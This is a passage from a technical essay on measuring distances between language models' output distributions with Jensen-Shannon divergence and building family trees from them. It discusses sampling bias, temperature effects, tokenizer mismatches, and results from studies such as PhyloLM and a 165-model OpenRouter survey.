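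The cut of 0.47 should not serve as a threshold for language models until someone reruns the analysis. Even a correctly scaled threshold would be hard to transfer, because it would depend on the bins and the amount of data as well as the currencies.

### Shape and co-movement

Studies of financial markets more often cluster assets by correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall on the same days. Shuffling the dates of a currency's returns would leave the histogram unchanged, so the JSD between the original and shuffled series would be 0, and a JSD tree would group them as identical. But a correlation tree would place them far apart, because their correlation would be close to 0.

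Chakraborty and colleagues also built a tree from correlations and found that it contained an artefact of a single day, 7 November 1995. In a series of 5,000 normalised returns, for example, a day on which two currencies both move by 50 standard deviations would add 50 × 50 / 5,000 = 0.5 to their correlation, but would account for only one five-thousandth of the probability in each histogram. It would still affect the histograms' shape, because it would supply half of each currency's variance, and normalisation would then squeeze all the other returns towards the centre.

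The investigators built a third tree from kurtosis, a single number measuring how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme values. Its cophenetic correlation with the JSD tree was only 0.2. Kurtosis discards most of a distribution's shape, so a lopsided distribution and its mirror image have the same kurtosis. Because kurtosis is the average fourth power of the normalised returns, it is even more sensitive to extremes than correlation is. The day in the example above would add 1,250 to the kurtosis, compared with a total of 3 for a normal distribution. The low agreement suggests that the JSD tree reflects much more than the frequency of extreme moves, but it does not establish which tree is the better guide to the economies.

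Marti, Very and Donnat (2015), in *Toward a generic representation of random variables for machine learning*, tested the difference between shape and co-movement with simulated data. Their distance has one part for shape, the Hellinger distance between histograms, and one for co-movement, based on whether the two series rank their days in the same order. A weight sets the balance between the parts. They generated sets of 200 series, each 5,000 steps long, with known clusters, and scored how well the algorithm recovered them. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is what random grouping would achieve on average. With average linkage, the scores were:

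| How the true clusters differ | Shape only | Co-movement only | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In shape | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| In co-movement | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| In both | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Each part failed to detect clusters of the other kind. Combining them worked well when both kinds of difference were present, but lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.25 when the clusters differed only in co-movement. An investigator who does not know which kind of structure to expect therefore cannot rely on combining them.

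Marti and colleagues then clustered 500 credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default, using about nine years of daily prices. The swaps separated first into Europe, Japan and the United States, then by credit quality, and then by industry when clustered by co-movement. They formed four groups that matched their standard deviations when clustered by shape. The currency study could not have found such groups because it normalised every currency to the same standard deviation. The meaning of "shape" therefore depends on what the investigator removes before comparing the distributions.

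An investigator comparing language models can face the same choice. Suppose two models answer the same set of yes-or-no probes. Each answers "yes" to half of them, but the two disagree on every probe. If the investigator pools each model's answers into one histogram, the two histograms are identical and the JSD is 0. If the investigator compares the models probe by probe, the JSD is 1 bit every time. Pooling discards the link between answers and prompts, just as a histogram of returns discards the dates.

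### Present shape and origin

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how much their tree depended on the numeraire, the currency used to express all the exchange rates. Changing the numeraire subtracts the new numeraire's return from every other currency's return on the same day, so it can alter every histogram. The trees from two numeraires had a cophenetic correlation of 0.52. Both trees used the same currencies and days, so they differed only because of the numeraire.

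The trees were even less stable over time. The investigators built a separate tree for each of four periods, and comparisons between periods gave cophenetic correlations of 0.23, 0.12 and 0.46. Some of the change may be noise, because each period has far fewer returns than the full dataset and so gives a rougher histogram. A check used by Marti and colleagues would help to separate noise from real change. They clustered the odd and even trading days of the same years independently, and the two sets of groups agreed with a score of 0.85. If currency trees from alternate days agreed much better than trees from different periods, noise could not explain most of the change.

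The four trees were also cut at different heights, between 0.65 and 0.90, which makes it harder to compare the groups from one period to the next. Still, some of the moves between groups have a plausible economic cause. The Icelandic króna and the Hong Kong dollar both left the groups of their economic peers after financial crises. Each was still the same currency with the same history, but the distribution of its returns had changed, and the algorithm grouped it by the new distribution. This result is useful for studying crises, but it would be an error if the goal were to establish where a currency came from.

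Similarly, heavy fine-tuning can make a language model's outputs closer to those of an unrelated model than to those of other models built from the same base. The tree will then group it with the unrelated model, even though its weights still descend from that base.

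## Which output distribution should be compared, and how many samples does it take?

A language model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so an investigator has to choose which prompts to use. They also have to decide whether to count a single word, the next token or a complete response as the output. These choices determine what access to the models the comparison needs, how much it costs, and whether the distances can distinguish related models from unrelated ones.

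### Four candidates

| Distribution | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answers | Text only | Many very short queries |
| Next-token probabilities on fixed contexts | The probability of every token, or repeated one-token samples | Comparing whole vocabularies, or many short queries |
| Whole responses | Text only | Many long outputs |
| Probabilities assigned to fixed texts | The probability of each token in a supplied text | One reading of each text |

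*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used one-word answers to probes such as requests for a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Ten tasks in four languages made 40 probes, and most models answered each one 30 times. Collecting answers from all 165 models cost $34.44, or $0.21 per model. Small samples are useful here because models are poor at choosing randomly. A uniform choice from 1 to 100 has an entropy of 6.64 bits, but the median entropy across all models and probes was 1.00 bit, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of the samples.

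Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes the distribution of their answers. Bruckner switched reasoning off where possible and excluded models that always reason, because an answer given after reasoning comes from a different process than an immediate one. One-word probes of this kind therefore can't place the excluded models in the tree.

The second option gives every model the same unfinished text and compares what comes next. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) cuts lines from mathematics and coding datasets after 20 to 100 characters and samples the continuation. It recommends 128 fragments with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model. Each fragment should have more than one plausible continuation. Every model would complete "May the force be with" in the same way, so that fragment would not help tell them apart.

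If a service returns the probability of every token, one query replaces all the samples for a fragment and removes the sampling error. *A Perplexity and Menger Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) computed the JSD this way after each word of Wikipedia passages and averaged the results. Giving both models the same text keeps the comparison fair, because models that write their own responses soon have different texts to continue.

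Chat services make this harder because they add hidden markers, and sometimes a system prompt, around the user's text, so the model continues something other than the fragment. Yax and colleagues built separate trees for models that could continue raw text and models they could reach only through a chat interface. Only 14 of their 45 proprietary models could continue raw text.

The last option uses only the probability that a model gives to the next token in a supplied text. One number per position isn't enough to calculate the full JSD, but grouping all other tokens into one category gives a two-category JSD, which is a lower bound on the full JSD. Zhang and Yang instead compared how each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, changed from word to word. Among the 28 possible pairs of eight models, the five closest pairs by their measure were the same as by the full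 JSD, in the same order. Their measure requires much less calculation because the full JSD compares every token in the vocabulary at every position.

### Why whole responses saturate

Whole responses are closest to what users see, and they can be collected without special access. But the JSD between two models' complete responses is usually so near its maximum that it is a poor measure of how similar the models are.

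The reason lies in the Bhattacharyya overlap, the sum of √(p(y)q(y)) over all answers. Suppose again that an observer sees an answer y and has to decide which of two equally likely models gave it. The probability that it came from the first is a = p/(p + q), and the uncertainty left, h(a), is never more than 2√(a(1 − a)), which equals 2√(pq)/(p + q). The answer appears with probability (p + q)/2, so it contributes at most √(pq) to the average uncertainty left. Adding up all the answers shows that the average is at most the overlap. The JSD is 1 bit minus this average, so:

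JSD ≥ 1 − overlap

If tokens are independent, the overlap between two models' responses is the product of their overlaps at each token. Two very similar models that overlap by 0.99 at each token have an overlap of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, over 500 tokens. The JSD between their responses is therefore at least 0.993 bits.

The same thing happens to the invented models A and B, which are 0.010 bits apart for one answer but at least 0.970 bits apart for a sequence of 500 independent answers. A and C are 0.365 bits apart for one answer and almost exactly 1 bit apart for 500. The distance between A and C is therefore about 36 times the distance between A and B for one answer, but at most about 3% larger for 500. In a tree built from the long sequences, all four models would look unrelated.

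Tokens in a real response are not independent, so the JSD will saturate at a different rate than it would if they were. In *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) compared the words in transcripts of guilty and not-guilty trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The overlap was 0.998 per word, so if words were independent, a long transcript would make the verdict easy to predict. But when they drew the words from a single trial, more words made the predictions worse. They inferred that trials come in several types, so the words of one trial are not independent draws from the pooled vocabulary. Dependence can slow saturation, but it can't make the JSD fall as responses get longer, because cutting responses short merges those with the same opening, and merging categories never raises the JSD.

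Sampling can also inflate the estimated JSD. If two sets of ten long responses have no response in common, the estimate is 1 bit, even if both sets came from the same model. Gao and colleagues found that tests based on exact matches lost power rapidly as responses grew from 1 to 50 tokens. Tests using their partial-match kernel retained more power.

Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in physics when they compared simulated magnets under different conditions in *Visualizing probabilistic models*. As they enlarged the magnets from 4 to 16 particles, the number of possible states rose from 16 to 65,536 and the distributions became almost equally far apart. To fix this, they use the negative logarithm of the overlap per observation. With natural logarithms, this is 0.007 for A and B and 0.316 for A and C, however many independent answers the sequence contains. But this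 measure violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.282 for B and C, so going from A to C through B gives a total of 0.289, which is less than the direct distance of 0.316.

A simpler solution is to compare one token or word at a time and average the divergences. The average stays between 0 and 1 bit and doesn't approach the maximum just because the text is longer.

### Averaging over prompts

To combine many prompts, the investigator calculates the JSD for each and takes the mean. The square root of the mean is still a proper distance and obeys the triangle inequality, because the mean is itself a JSD. It is the JSD between the two models' distributions of prompt-answer pairs, where the prompt is drawn at random from the list.

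Averaging the square roots of the per-probe JSDs also gives a proper distance, but it gives less weight to a few large disagreements than taking the root of the mean JSD does. Suppose two models have identical output distributions on one probe (a JSD of 0) and no answers in common on another (1 bit), while a second pair has a JSD of 0.25 bits on both probes. The mean of the roots is 0.5 for each pair, but the root of the mean is 0.707 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

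Every pair of models must be compared on the same prompts. If refusals or failed queries leave some pairs with different prompts, the distances no longer share one set of outcomes, and the triangle inequality can fail. Bruckner included a probe in a comparison only if both models had given at least ten valid answers to it. This rule had little effect, since 6,572 of the 6,600 model-probe combinations met it.

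### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers use different tokenizers. One model may write "Biden" as a single token, while another writes "Bi" and then "den". If both models always give this answer, the JSD between their first-token distributions is 1 bit, even though the text is the same.

Yax and colleagues dealt with this by asking for at least four tokens and comparing only the first four characters, so both models would have answered "Bide". This merges some different words, such as "internet" and "interest". Bruckner compared whole words, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation and converting Chinese and Arabic numerals to the digits 0 to 9. Both methods combine categories, so they can hide a real difference but never create one.

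Gao and colleagues converted whole responses to characters. This works for any pair of models but makes differences harder to detect, because a 50-token response becomes a sequence of up to about 1,000 characters.

Comparing full next-token distributions requires the two vocabularies to match. Zhang and Yang accepted a pair of models only if the number of tokens they shared was at least 70% of their average vocabulary size. This limited their JSD comparison to eight models, none from the Llama family. A tree needs a distance for every pair, so if one model has an unusual tokenizer, the investigator must either leave it out or compare text instead.

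### Temperature

The sampling temperature changes the distances between models as well as the variety of their answers. Applying different temperatures to the invented models gives these values in bits:

| Temperature | JSD between A and B | JSD between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.795 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

High temperatures make the models' output distributions more similar. As the temperature approaches zero, each model gives only its most likely answer, so the distributions of A and B become identical, while those of A and C stop overlapping. Across many prompts, the mean JSD at zero temperature is the share of prompts on which the two models' most likely answers differ. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that compare only the most likely outputs, because users often sample others.

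At zero temperature, one answer per prompt should be enough, but the hardware and software that run a model can still introduce variation. Bruckner took three answers at zero temperature and found that all three agreed in 90.4% of cases when they came from one provider, and in 84.5% when they came from different providers of the same model.

Sampling two models at different temperatures can distort the comparison more than choosing a poor temperature for both. The JSD between A at temperature 1 and the same model at temperature 0.5 is 0.054 bits, more than five times the divergence between A and B at temperature 1. An investigator who used each service's default temperature could therefore conclude that A was closer to B than to another copy of A. Yax and colleagues did not study how temperature affects their trees.

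### Truncated and nearly flat distributions

Some services give probabilities for only the most likely tokens, perhaps the top 20, so the investigator doesn't know how the remaining probability is divided. A safe approach is to keep the tokens that appear on both models' lists and merge everything else into one category, which gives a lower bound on the JSD. If the investigator instead drops the rest and rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1, the result may be too high or too low.

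Rescaling can change the JSD greatly when the distributions are nearly flat. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. Model X gives each of the first 50 a probability of 0.011 and each of the others 0.009, and model Y does the reverse. The JSD is only 0.007 bits, so X and Y appear even closer than A and B. But if the investigator keeps only the most likely answers, up to a total probability of 0.55, X keeps the first 50 and Y the last 50. They then have no answers in common, so the JSD is 1 bit.

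Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) found this pattern in trained models in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*. They trained three groups of five models to fill in missing tokens, one group on English text and two on plant DNA. The models in each group had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. The English models made confident predictions, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution of more than 10 bits out of a possible 12. The DNA models' predictions had a divergence of about 3 bits or less than 1 bit, depending on the tokenizer.

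The DNA models were about as close to one another as the English models were, measured by average Jensen-Shannon distance. This was because each DNA model gave roughly the same probability to every token, not because they gave high probability to the same tokens. When Rochkoulets and colleagues kept only the most likely part of each distribution, the distances between the DNA models grew, while those between the English models barely changed.

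A small JSD is thus weak evidence of a relationship if both models answer the prompt almost at random, or if the prompt has an obvious answer that every model gives. Reporting the entropy of the answers next to the JSD reveals both situations, and comparing the JSD with that of unrelated models on the same prompt shows whether the pair is unusually close.

### How identical models come to look different

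The calculations so far assume that the investigator knows the probabilities. When they are estimated from samples, even two copies of one model will give slightly different counts, and because the JSD can't be negative, these differences always push the estimate above zero.

The size of the error follows from the entropy formula for the JSD. A sample of n answers looks less varied than the distribution it came from, because chance makes some answers too common and others too rare. If there are K possible answers, the entropy of the sample is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) on average, in natural-logarithm units. For two identical models, this applies to each model's entropy. The midpoint combines both samples and so has 2n answers, which makes its entropy too low by only (K − 1)/(4n). The JSD is the midpoint's entropy minus the average of the other two, so the estimate is too high by (K −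 1)/(2n) − (K − 1)/(4n) = (K − 1)/(4n). Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

average JSD between two identical models ≈ (K − 1) / (4n ln 2)

Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) derive nearly the same result in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, with K in place of K − 1. The approximation holds when n is well above K. With three possible answers and 30 samples from each model, the formula with K − 1 gives an error of 2/(120 × 0.693) = 0.024 bits, more than twice the true divergence between A and B. On average, A and B would appear to be about 0.034 bits apart. Reducing the error to 0.001 bits would take about 720 samples from each model.

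The error varies between pairs. Sampling inflates the estimated JSD between similar models, but two models with no answers in common have an estimate of exactly 1 bit at any sample size. The error is also larger for models that give more varied answers, because their K is larger in practice, and a tree may show them as outliers for that reason alone.

Unequal sample sizes create another false pattern. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) gives the error a separate term for each sample, and each term shrinks as its sample grows. Bruckner took 30 answers per probe from most models but only 15 from the most expensive ones. With three possible answers, the error would be about 0.024 bits between two cheap models, 0.036 between a cheap and an expensive one, and 0.048 between two expensive ones. Randomly discarding answers until every model has the same number removes these differences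 in error.

Using more prompts reduces the noise in the estimate but not its bias. For two identical models, whose true divergence is zero, the estimate from three possible answers and 30 samples has a mean and standard deviation of about 0.024 bits. Averaging over 40 such prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.004 bits but leaves the mean at 0.024, because the estimate is biased upward on every prompt.

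Yax and colleagues saw both effects, although they used a different measure of similarity. They repeated their measurements with eight separate sets of text fragments. Using more fragments made the results more consistent across sets, while taking more samples per fragment hardly affected consistency. But with too few samples, the results were consistent but wrong, because every model looked different from every other. A tree that stays the same when the measurement is repeated therefore doesn't show that the investigator took enough samples.

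Open-ended prompts require even more samples. If the prompt asks for a random word, new answers keep appearing as the sample grows, so K grows too. Gerlach and colleagues showed that for such distributions the error falls more slowly than 1/n. In one of their examples, the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many samples instead of twice as many. They also drew two samples of about 100,000 words from the same distribution of English word frequencies, and the estimated JSD was still about 0.1 bits, although the true value is zero.

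### Baselines and corrections

The most direct check is to compare a model with itself. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, assigning them alternately so that both halves covered the same period, and calculated the JSD between the halves. The median for a single probe was 0.075 bits, about what the formula gives for four possible answers and 15 samples. The median between halves from different models was 0.489 bits. Both comparisons need to use halves because a half has roughly twice the sampling error of the full sample.

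The same data show how much the number of probes matters for checking whether an endpoint serves a particular model. The tester accepts the endpoint if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one:

| Probes | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
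| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

Eight probes with 15 answers each take 120 queries, and increasing to 40 probes removes only about a third of the errors. These figures are for recognising the same model, so they don't show how many queries it takes to recognise a related one.

Gerlach and colleagues describe a baseline for a single pair of models. The investigator pools the two models' answers, draws two new samples of the original sizes from the pool, and calculates the JSD between them. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect if both models had the same distribution.

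Other methods are meant to remove the error. Miller's correction adds the expected shortfall back to each entropy, using the number of different answers in the sample as K. Gerlach and colleagues tested this and two more elaborate estimators on samples from identical sources. All three reduced the error, but for real word frequencies the error still fell slowly as the samples grew.

The bootstrap estimates the error from the data. The investigator treats each model's observed answers as if they were its true distribution, draws new samples of the same size from them, and calculates the JSD again. These second-round samples add roughly the same error that the first round did. DeDeo and colleagues therefore calculate:

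corrected JSD = 2 × measured JSD − average JSD of the resamples

If A and B measure 0.034 bits apart and the resamples average 0.058, the corrected value is 0.010. The spread of the resamples also gives a margin of error. The corrected value can be slightly negative for very similar models, so the investigator has to set negative values to zero before taking the square root. This correction doesn't work for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which would be infinite for many of the resamples.

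DeDeo and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when there are at least as many samples as categories. *Predictable drift in collective cultural attention* (2025), a study of library loans, used it with 500 resamples after limiting comparisons between groups of borrowers to the 10,000 most popular books in each. An investigator comparing models could similarly put rare answers into one category, but this would lose any evidence they contain.

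Gerlach and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by replacing the entropy with a version based on squared probabilities. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n, even for open-ended answers. The divergence becomes one quarter of the sum of (p − q)² over all answers, or one quarter of the MMD with exact matching. Squaring gives rare answers very little weight, so this measure is more reliable but may miss an unusual phrase that two related models share.

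### Testing the tree

Even when the distances are correct, the tree can be fragile if two possible joins have nearly the same height. Evolutionary biologists test for this by building many trees from resampled data, and the same method works for language models. With 40 probes, the investigator draws 40 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the distances and builds a new tree. After 1,000 repetitions, a group that appears in 950 of the trees has 95% support.

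Resampling should keep similar probes together. Bruckner's 40 probes are ten tasks in four languages, and a model that often answers 42 in English may also do so in Chinese. Drawing ten tasks, each with all four languages, avoids treating the four versions of a task as independent evidence.

The investigator can also resample the answers to each probe, but this adds a second round of sampling error to every distance. Without the bootstrap correction, close models will tend to join higher in the resampled trees than in the original tree.

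Support measures how much a group depends on the investigator's choice of probes. It doesn't detect an error that affects all the probes. For example, if one service runs its models at a lower temperature than the other services do, those models may form a group in all 1,000 trees.

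## Do the resulting groups match the known families of models?

Bruckner's study of one-word answers comes closest to the proposed method. In July 2026 Bruckner queried 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many companies' servers. Bruckner measured the distance between two models as the JSD averaged over the 40 probes, then built a tree from the distances using average linkage. Each model also got one of 19 family labels, based on what developers have published about their base models. A model's closest neighbour usually has the same label, but the tree does not divide into the 19 families.

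### Finding each model's closest relative

To test the distances, Bruckner predicted that each model belonged to the same family as its nearest neighbour. The prediction was right for 97 (59.5%) of the 163 models that had a relative in the collection. Bruckner gives the chance rate as 18.4%, which is the score for answering "Qwen" every time, because 30 of the 163 are Qwen models. Picking a neighbour at random would be right about 9% of the time.

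Results varied widely between families. This table covers the labels with at least eight models:

| Label | Models | Share whose nearest neighbour had the same label | Share of matches to this label that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
| Other | 17 | 6% | 20% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
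| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |

Every model whose nearest neighbour was a GLM model was also a GLM model, but half of the models whose nearest neighbour was a Qwen model came from other families. Results were worst for small families. Eight of these have 24 models between them, and judging by the figures, only six of the 24 had a nearest neighbour from their own family.

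The "Other" label covers 17 models from unrelated companies, so there is no family to recover. Counting only the models with a real family label raises the accuracy to 66%. Some of the matches counted as errors are also correct. For example, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, but it counts as a miss because Bruckner had not labeled it DeepSeek.

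The 59.5% is good evidence that one-word answers carry information about a model's origins, but it isn't the probability that a new match is correct, because that depends on the families in the collection. A model with no relatives there still has a nearest neighbour, so its match will always be wrong. Bruckner's calculation leaves out the two models in this position.

A shared family label doesn't prove shared ancestry. Outsiders can't check whether successive closed models, such as those in the GPT and Claude families, started from the same weights. Developers also reuse training data and methods, which can make separately trained models similar. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, measured this effect with PhyloLM, the distance that Yax and colleagues calculate from short continuations. The median distance was 0.249 for fine-tuned models and their relatives, 0.779 for independent models from the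 same laboratory, and 1.159 for independent models from different laboratories. Some of Bruckner's correct matches may therefore reflect a common developer rather than a common ancestor.

### Why the tree scores worse

Placing whole families together in a tree is harder than finding one relative for each model. Bruckner cut the tree at the height that leaves 19 groups and compared them with the 19 labels using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of models belong together. The tree scored 0.023, on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0.

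The cophenetic correlation was 0.886, so the tree represents the distances fairly well. Bruckner attributes the low score to the family signal being local. Suppose 12 models form three families of four, each made up of two close pairs. If the two pairs in a family are as far from each other as from everything else, each model's nearest neighbour belongs to its own family, but no cut of the tree can recover the families.

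The score also depends on the number of groups. Average linkage leaves an unusual model on its own until late in the process, and each such model uses up one of the 19 groups. If the 17 "other" models and one more each stood alone, the remaining 147 would form a single group. That grouping would score about 0.02, even if every join inside the large group were correct. A lower cut would break up the large group and might score much better, but an investigator who didn't already know the families couldn't choose the cut by its score.

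### Endpoints in unexpected places

The clearest anomaly in Bruckner's data was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its distance from Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public, was 0.141. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between halves from different models. Bruckner concludes that the Palmyra endpoint is "distributionally indistinguishable" from Qwen.

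This comparison may overstate the match. Half-samples have more sampling error than full samples, so if the 0.141 distance comes from full samples, the right baseline could be as low as 0.07. Still, 0.141 is far below the usual distance between different models. The distance alone doesn't show whether the model is a renamed Qwen model or a lightly fine-tuned one, since either could produce this result. Bruckner presents it as a statistical finding and does not accuse the company of anything.

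Clustering can also fail to show known ancestry. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from a Llama model, as its name indicates, but it was closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy later training. A model that matches another family may therefore still descend from Llama.

The same model can look different on two companies' servers. Bruckner had enough data to compare 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and the median distance was 0.227. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. That threshold is too low to support Bruckner's description of these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. For example, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, less than the median of 0.463 for different models. The most extreme pair, two endpoints for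 Llama 3.2 3B, did exceed that median, at 0.716.

Outputs from the same model could differ between providers because of updated weights, quantization or caching. All of these may be legitimate, but the differences still make a family tree less reliable. Cogito was between 0.268 and 0.308 from its three closest DeepSeek models, not much more than the typical distance between two providers of the same model. If an investigator gets a parent model from one provider and its child from another, the measured distance may reflect differences between the providers as much as differences between the models.

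Identity checks become less accurate for the same reason. Bruckner's identity test had an equal error rate of 7.3% and an AUC of 0.971, but the AUC fell to 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different provider. The AUC is the probability that a same-model pair is closer than a different-model pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) also clustered models by Jensen-Shannon distance. In one of their tasks, a model must either continue a string of zeros and ones or end it. Across 80 runs, quantized copies of one model were 0.20 apart on average and different models were 0.51 apart, so the copies were grouped together in the clustering tree. However, copies are easier to recognise than relatives because copies start with identical weights.

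Ozelim and Zenil warn that their clustering mostly reflects when models end the string. Two models could be neighbours because both stop early, even if they produce different digits. They also found that outputs differed greatly between services. At temperature zero, one version of Google's Gemma 4 gave identical output through Google's service and on the researchers' own computer for only 18% of prompts.

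### PhyloLM and the genetic analogy

Yax and colleagues took their method from population genetics, which compares populations by how common each variant of a gene is. In PhyloLM, an unfinished text plays the part of a gene, the possible continuations are its variants, and a model is a population. The similarity between two models is:

S(P, Q) = Σ p(y) q(y) / √(Σ p(y)² × Σ q(y)²)

The sums cover every continuation of every text. The distance, named after the geneticist Masatoshi Nei, is −ln S. For the invented models A and B, S is 0.983 and the distance is 0.017. For A and C, S is 0.333 and the distance is 1.099. Ranking the six pairs among the four models by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by JSD.

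Nei's distance is infinite when two models have no continuation in common, whereas the JSD never exceeds 1 bit. Unlike the JSD, it gives rare answers little weight, as does the divergence based on squared probabilities. It also violates the triangle inequality, since the distance from A to C through B is 0.017 + 0.964 = 0.981, less than the direct distance of 1.099. Yax and colleagues could still use it because neighbour joining doesn't require the inequality.

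The first test used a part of the Mistral family whose history the developers had published. With texts from a mathematics dataset, the method reconstructed the tree of five models correctly. With texts from a coding dataset, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. This is a small test, because five models have only 15 possible unrooted trees if every join has two branches, so a random guess would be right once in 15 tries.

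The full collection had 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Among the models that could continue raw text, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear clusters, and the Llama models also separated by version and size. But OPT, Pythia, Falcon and several GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues note that the developers of OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models all used versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They suggest that some GPT-3 models may be close to these for the same reason. Models trained independently on similar data can therefore form a group that looks like a family.

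In the tree of chat models, Google's PaLM and Gemini models shared a branch, with Gemini further along it, and Claude had its own branch. Yax and colleagues took Gemini's position as a sign that it improves on PaLM and may share training data with it. The tree supports a resemblance between the two, but Gemini's greater distance from the centre is not evidence that it came later than PaLM or started from it.

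Mistral 7B is the parent of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, but neighbour joining places all three at the tips of branches, as if they were siblings. Biologists usually build such trees for living species whose common ancestors are extinct, whereas a base model often remains in use alongside its descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes the same criticism of PhyloLM, whose tree also has no root to show the direction of descent.

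PhyloLM is also harder to apply to newer models that reason before answering, because it normally requests five tokens and these models return no visible text within that limit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied the distance to 30 recent models by allowing up to 32,768 tokens and comparing the first four characters of the final text. The comparison therefore uses only text written after reasoning, which Bruckner chose to exclude.

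### A map of 1,018 models

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models without generating text. It uses the same 10,000 passages for every model, each about 1,000 bytes long, from the Pile, a public training dataset. Each model is represented as a point whose 10,000 coordinates are the log-probabilities it assigns to the passages. The method subtracts each model's average from its coordinates, so the squared distance between two points, divided by 10,000, is the variance across passages of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

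This variance is related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

2 D(P‖Q) ≈ variance of (ln p(x) − ln q(x))

To see why, let r be ln p(x) − ln q(x), and suppose the passages come from P. The average of r is then D(P‖Q) by definition. The average of e^(−r) is exactly 1, because it is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x). If r is small, e^(−r) is approximately 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r must be about half the average of r². The average of r is so small that its square is negligible, so the average of r² is almost equal to the variance of r.

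For A and B, with answers drawn from their midpoint, half the variance is 0.028 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.041 bits. This lies between the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, 0.039 and 0.042 bits. It is also about four times the JSD of 0.010 bits, as it is for any two distributions that differ only slightly. For A and C, which are further apart, the approximation gives 2.19 bits, but the true divergence is 1.68. Distances between closely related models are therefore easier to interpret than distances between unrelated ones.

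The approximation also assumes that both models predict the passages well. In a test on 287 models with the same tokenizer, squared distances correlated at 0.904 with an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The test used an estimate because calculating the exact divergence over all possible texts is impractical.

On a two-dimensional map of all 1,018 models, those of the same type, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tended to form distinct regions. The paper also shows a dendrogram of the 100 most downloaded models, with the names coloured by type. The main text gives no score for how well the branches match the types, so there is no accuracy to compare with Bruckner's 59.5%.

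The lists of nearest neighbours are more informative. Nine of the ten models closest to Llama 3 8B have "Llama 3" in their names, and the closest is a copy at almost zero distance. But all ten neighbours of Google's CodeGemma 2B are coding models from other developers, and none is a Gemma model. The distances, which a list of names doesn't show, also differ greatly. Llama 3 8B's ten neighbours are all at most 0.33 bits per byte of text away, while CodeGemma's closest neighbour is 2.5 bits per byte away.

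A parent model's closest neighbour need not be its child. DeepSeek's 7B base model is 0.36 bits per byte from its own chat version, but only 0.19 from the base version of a 16B DeepSeek model with a different architecture. Fine-tuning for conversation evidently changed the 7B model's probabilities for these passages by more than the two base models differ.

The choice of passages affects all these results. Adding more code would separate coding models more finely. Models trained on the Pile also give its passages unusually high probabilities. Subtracting each model's average removes this increase if it is the same across all passages, but not if it is limited to particular ones.

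### A tree from published JSD values

Zhang and Yang used the next-token JSD between their eight models only to judge their own measure, and didn't build a tree. Average linkage on their published values gives these joins:

| Join | Height (mean JSD) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B and Dolly v2 7B | 0.071 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium | 0.092 |
| OPT-125M and GPT-Neo-125M | 0.119 |
| Dolly v1 6B with Pythia-6.9B and Dolly v2 | 0.124 |
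| Pythia-160M with OPT-125M and GPT-Neo-125M | 0.131 |
| The two GPT-2 models with OPT-125M, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M | 0.139 |
| All eight models | 0.239 |

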